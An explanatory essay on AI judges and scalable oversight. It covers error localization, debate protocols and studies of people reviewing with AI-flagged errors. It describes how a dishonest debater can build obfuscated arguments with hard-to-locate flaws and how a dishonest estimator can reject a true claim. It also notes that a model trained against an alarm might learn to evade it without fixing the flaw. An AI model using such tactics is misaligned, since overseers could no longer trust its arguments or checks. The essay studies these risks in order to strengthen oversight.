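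If a judge's verdicts are accurate, a developer can often do without the locations of errors. A model can easily write another short answer, so it hardly matters if the judge discards a few sound ones. Locations matter more in longer work. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of limiting the risk that a medical summary contains an unsupported sentence without a warning. Rejecting whole summaries controlled the risk but threw out 28 to 84% of them, including many with no unsupported sentence. Flagging individual sentences controlled the same risk by marking 8 to 24% of sentences, and it kept every summary.

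Training a judge to locate errors can also improve its verdicts. Lightman and colleagues used reward models to choose among many solutions to competition problems, a task that requires verdicts but not error locations. According to Recchia and colleagues, the model trained on labels for individual steps chose correctly 78% of the time, substantially more often than one trained on final answers. Recchia and colleagues also argue that a correct verdict isn't enough evidence that an oversight method works. A judge that rejects flawed work for the wrong reason may stop being right when the problems get harder.

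### What people do with a flag

How much harm a wrong location does depends on how people check it. Suppose they use o4-mini on 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions. At its rates from *C2-Faith*, it flags 94 of the flawed solutions and names the right step in 68 of those. It also flags 40 of the sound solutions. The table is based on the assumption that people never misjudge a step and find any error when they read a whole solution.

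| What people do with a flagged solution | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions rejected | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it unchecked | 94 | 40 | None |
| Check the named step and accept the solution if that step is sound | 68 | 0 | 134 steps |
| Check the named step and reread the whole solution if that step is sound | 94 | 0 | 134 steps and 66 solutions |
| Reread the whole solution | 94 | 0 | 134 solutions |

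A reviewer who checks only the named step misses 26 flawed solutions that the judge had flagged, and these misses are the gap between detection and localization. The reviewer can avoid them by rereading the whole solution whenever the named step is sound, which still takes half as many full readings as working without the locations. The gap matters most where people need the most help, because when the work is too long or too hard to reread, only the first two options are left.

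People can check an AI's individual complaints about quite difficult work. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83%). In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, the checker found 60%, and people who only checked its complaints would not find the other 40%.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

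Sometimes even a single step is too hard for a person to check. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to solve this. Two models argue in front of a human judge until their disagreement comes down to something the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a step where the function calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, and doesn't have to understand the rest of the code.

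If each round of debate halves the part of the argument in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. But the critic has to choose the half with the error every time, so debate depends on the critic's ability to locate errors, even though the judge may need very little of that ability.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics and other questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step failed. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

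Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number does have factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But an honest debater couldn't reliably tell which claim is false without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that the test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

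They also describe a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the conclusion is right and has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong, then defends each new subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, without ever having to know which assumptions are false.

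To see why this is a problem for the judge, suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which have to be true. There is an even chance that the argument is sound or that exactly one step is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. The judge checks steps at random.

| Steps checked, all sound | Chance that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |

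The judge learns almost nothing from checking ten steps. The honest debater can't help the judge find the error, because the most they can accurately say about any one step is that it has a 1% chance of being false, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Checking steps at random works much better if an argument fails only when many of its steps are false. If a wrong conclusion required 30 false steps out of 100, five random checks would find at least one 84% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted for arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search, but they think neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

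### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to locate the error. A prover model divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator model gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and a person judges the last round.

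In a simplified single round with the flawed 100-step argument, the estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover challenges that estimate as too low for a step, it wins 0.01 points when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. A prover that can't locate the flaw gains 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0 points on average, so it can't gain from an error that neither side can find. A prover that could locate the flaw would win 0.99 points by choosing the false step and challenging the estimate as too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the estimator can use the same abilities as the prover.

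The same numbers are also a problem for an honest prover. Suppose all 100 steps are true. A dishonest estimator can claim that one is false without saying which, give each step a 99% chance of being true, and reject the conclusion. The estimator is wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so the prover can win only 0.01 by challenging any one estimate.

An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error per step can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty. Suppose instead that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies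 do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 3, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which would be far too small to train a model on. The researchers suggest using stable arguments for uncertain evidence and having the debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean.

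If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This is safe, but Barnes doesn't think it solves the original problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the protocol, she points out that it was always possible to avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also losing the honest arguments that look the same.

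The proof also leaves practical questions open. It shows that honesty is the better strategy on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge is right about every question, and it assumes that the final human judgments are correct. Raising the number of subclaims per round from 5 to 10 multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about 65,000. Nobody knows how often real questions have stable arguments. The first version of the theorem also defined stability wrongly, which the researchers corrected in a revision dated July 2026.

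The theory also assumes that training finds the strategies it describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages, and the models settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses or conveyed no information. They blame a mismatch between the incentives and what training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their models had only about a billion parameters, which makes them very weak by current standards. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. A test with much stronger models would be more informative.

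### What highlighted errors do for people

Error locations help human reviewers only if they change what the reviewers do. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators. In the main experiment, 24 of them corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights on errors flagged by xCOMET, on words the translation model had been uncertain about, or on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

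None of the highlights consistently saved time. Two-thirds of the translators who saw highlights were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts as they later were without them, but the same proportion were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term leads translators to check terminology, while a highlighted style problem is quick to fix.

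Translators with highlights did correct 16 to 20% more of the 13 critical errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Yet most of these translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed, and several found the highlights distracting. More accurate highlights might not change this, because the translators who saw human-made ones were hardly more positive. But with only three translators per language for each kind of highlight, small differences could easily be due to chance.

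Legal reviewers saved more time. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt claim, a court can rule for the debt collector by default, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed such cases, whose files average about 55 pages. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI recommendation for each requirement, with quotes they could view in the original document. The assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.

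| Requirement | Right without AI | Right with AI | AI alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proved and recent enough | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt is proved | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address is proved | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt is documented | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

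Students improved most on facts they would otherwise have had to search for across many pages, which is where one would expect a location to help. But the AI alone was almost as accurate as the assisted students, so they could have got most of the improvement just by following its recommendations. A third group that saw the recommendations without the quotes would have shown how much the locations added.

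Reviewers can also receive flags without changing what they correct. In Bedi and colleagues' study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of medical summaries, about half of them with flags. Some flags marked unsupported sentences, and others marked important sentences in the source that the summary had left out. With flags, 79% of the omissions were either flagged or noticed by the clinician, compared with 50% without, but the 79% includes flags the clinician may have ignored. The clinicians themselves noticed 60% of the omissions with flags and 50% without, a difference that could be chance, and reviews took just as long. They also corrected unsupported sentences about equally often whether or not the system had flagged them. All three clinicians co-wrote the paper, so this evidence is very preliminary.

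Pointing to omissions was especially inefficient. To keep the expected share of missed omissions below 15%, the system had to mark 62 to 72% of the source sentences in the three sets with the longest documents. A clinician would save little effort by reading only the marked sentences instead of the whole source.

### When the AI is wrong

Wrong advice can do harm if people trust it. The students in Worledge and colleagues' study caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rating teaching videos saw an AI judge's ratings, some of which the researchers had changed. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they seldom followed the wrong ratings. They revised 21% of 312 ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating,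 and only 17% of those revisions (about 11) counted as misdirected. Reviewers who see the AI's opinion before forming their own may be easier to mislead.

The form of the advice matters too. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people who report illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help people weigh the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people chose the correct legal provision 28 percentage points more often with evaluative assistance. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research which found that free-form explanations can make people rely too much on wrong advice, while evidence they can check reduces this. A judge's quote from the work is therefore probably safer than a fluent explanation of its errors.

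An AI judge that points to evidence can help people even when they disagree with its verdict. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants said they used the AI's highlights to see why its judgment differed from theirs and then rechecked their own. These are their impressions, not measured improvements.

### Alarms that nobody can explain

A more basic worry is that a model may detect a flaw that it can't explain. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in a text. It may identify the best word from many statistical patterns that it can't describe. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate could reward the model for choosing that one instead. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about human experts, who are often justifiably confident in a conclusion that they can't prove step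 by step to a layperson. Overseers who count only the objections that a model can explain would miss this kind of knowledge.

A judge that flags reports without giving reasons can still help people decide which ones to read. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports have a serious flaw, and the judge flags 8 of them along with 10% of the sound ones. Inspectors would find those 8 by reading 107 reports instead of 1,000, which is worthwhile even though 99 of the 107 are sound.

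Inspection works only if the inspectors can recognize the flaw when they read the whole report. If they can't, they have to choose between rejecting all 107 reports and using some that are flawed. Rejecting them all may be reasonable when a mistake would be dangerous and replacements are easy to get. Using the same alarm as a reward in training is riskier, because the model might learn to avoid whatever sets off the alarm without fixing the flaw, and nobody could check what set it off.

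When a judge raises an alarm but can't locate the error, the alarm's credibility also depends on how well the judge usually locates that kind of error. Barnes hopes for a form of debate that could show whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. By planting errors in similar work, developers can roughly estimate how often the judge can locate the errors it detects. If it can locate nearly all of them, an alarm without a location is more likely to be false. If it can locate only half, the missing location is weak evidence that the work is sound.
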